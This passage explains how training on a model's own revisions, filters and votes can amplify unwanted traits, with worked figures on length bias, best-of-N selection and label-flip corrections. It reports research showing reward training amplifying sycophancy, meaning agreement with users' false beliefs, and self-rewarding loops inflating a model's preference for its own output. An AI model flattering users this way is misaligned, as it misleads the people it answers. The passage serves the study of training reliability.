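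A bias toward length can do more harm than a false belief, because length often distinguishes the revision from the draft. Suppose every revision is longer than its draft, but only 70% are more accurate. A model that learns to prefer accuracy alone can't get its average DPO loss below about 0.61, while one that learns to prefer length can bring it close to zero. The pairs therefore train the model to prefer length more strongly than accuracy, the opposite of what the developer wanted. The repeated emojis in Zhang's revisions similarly spread to the trained model's style, though through imitation.

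Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on a reward changes the frequency of any trait. Their main subject was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. They proved that a trait becomes more common exactly when it goes along with high reward among the answers the model already gives. In the simplest case, where answers with the trait all score g points higher than the rest,

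new odds of the trait = old odds × e^(k × g)

where k is the strength of the training. If 30% of answers are long and each scores one point more than a short one, training at k = 1 makes 54% of answers long, and k = 2 makes it 76%.

Best-of-N selection has the same effect. If 30% of answers are long and the scorer always ranks long answers above short ones, the best of eight is long unless all eight are short, which gives a probability of 1 - 0.7^8, or 94%. A very rare trait stays fairly rare, since one that appears in 0.1% of answers rises only to 0.8%. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues found that a model already confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy to amplify. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and in every setup the model's behaviour drifted in the direction the rewards favoured.

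A model that judges its own output can produce a biased reward. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-rewarding training loops amplify models' preference for their own output. It also describes work on libraries of reusable skills, where a judge's false approvals became a systematic bias that more samples couldn't correct once the error rate was high enough.

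### Choosing which revisions to keep

A developer can discard bad revisions before training, but a filter removes only the mistakes it can detect. Suppose 70 of 100 revisions are good, 15 contain scattered mistakes and 15 share a systematic mistake that the model believes to be correct. If the model filters its own revisions, it might approve 90% of the good ones, 10% of those with scattered mistakes and 90% of those with the systematic mistake. That leaves 63 good revisions and 15 bad ones, so the error rate falls from 30% to 19%. But 90% of the remaining bad revisions now contain the systematic mistake, which training can't average out.

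*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* lists correct final answers, written principles and majority votes as filters, and identifies filter quality as the bottleneck when one model both writes and judges. Majority voting works well when mistakes are scattered, since any one wrong answer rarely gets more votes than the right one. It can make things worse when the model confidently holds a false belief. Suppose a developer keeps an answer only if at least seven of ten attempts agree on it. If the model is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the right answer passes 38% of the time, while a false answer that the model gives 80% of the time passes 88% of the time.

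*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), in which a model learns from problems it wrote itself, acknowledges that its checks measure whether the model is consistent with itself, so consistent mistakes still enter the training. The method reduces the damage by showing the generated answer to a teacher copy of the model instead of having the student imitate that answer. It outperformed imitation and reinforcement learning on the same data. The paper suggests adding checks with tools or retrieved documents.

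Comparing answers across different questions is a stricter test than repeating one question. A model that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899 may also answer that it was built for the 1889 World's Fair. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability. The model scores the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on. The two Eiffel Tower answers conflict, so a search for the most coherent set would probably change one of them.

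Qiu and colleagues show that several methods of improving without labels, including debate between copies of a model, optimise coherence or something close to it. They prove that using a pretrained model to measure coherence gives the best worst-case guarantee in a broad family of methods when that model is the closest available approximation to the truth. This condition limits the approach, because if the pretraining text contains a widespread myth along with claims that support it, the most coherent set of claims will include the myth.

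In preference pairs, a developer can balance out a consistent surface difference between drafts and revisions. If revisions are longer than their drafts in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, and length is unrelated to accuracy, the pairs don't teach the model to prefer longer or shorter answers. A developer can also give less weight to pairs that may be mislabeled. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each label is wrong, ignores pairs where that chance is 50%, and can reverse the labels of pairs where it is higher.

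*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* only reduces the weight of suspect pairs. Models trained this way on flipped labels won 53% to 55% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on clean labels. But the method identified only about 30% of the flips, and it won 52.8% of comparisons even when no labels were flipped, which means that much of its advantage didn't come from finding bad labels.

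*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for a known flip rate ε:

[(1 - ε) × loss(z) - ε × loss(-z)] / (1 - 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. It can't be used when the flip rate ε is 0.5, because its denominator is then zero, and a single average flip rate doesn't describe mistakes that cluster in certain kinds of pairs.

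An outside check can catch mistakes that the model's own judgement misses, but only if it covers the right cases. For each task in Strozzi's experiment, the model saw two examples of a text transformation and wrote eight programs. At least one program fitted both examples on 59% of tasks, but only 47% of tasks had one that also worked on examples the model hadn't seen. Training used only programs that also passed these hidden examples.

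The hidden examples can't be used to choose an answer at test time, so Strozzi trained a critic on the checker's earlier verdicts. On tasks where the surviving programs disagreed on the hidden examples, the critic picked a correct one 93% of the time, compared with 53% for taking any program that fitted the visible examples. The critic couldn't help when all eight programs were wrong.
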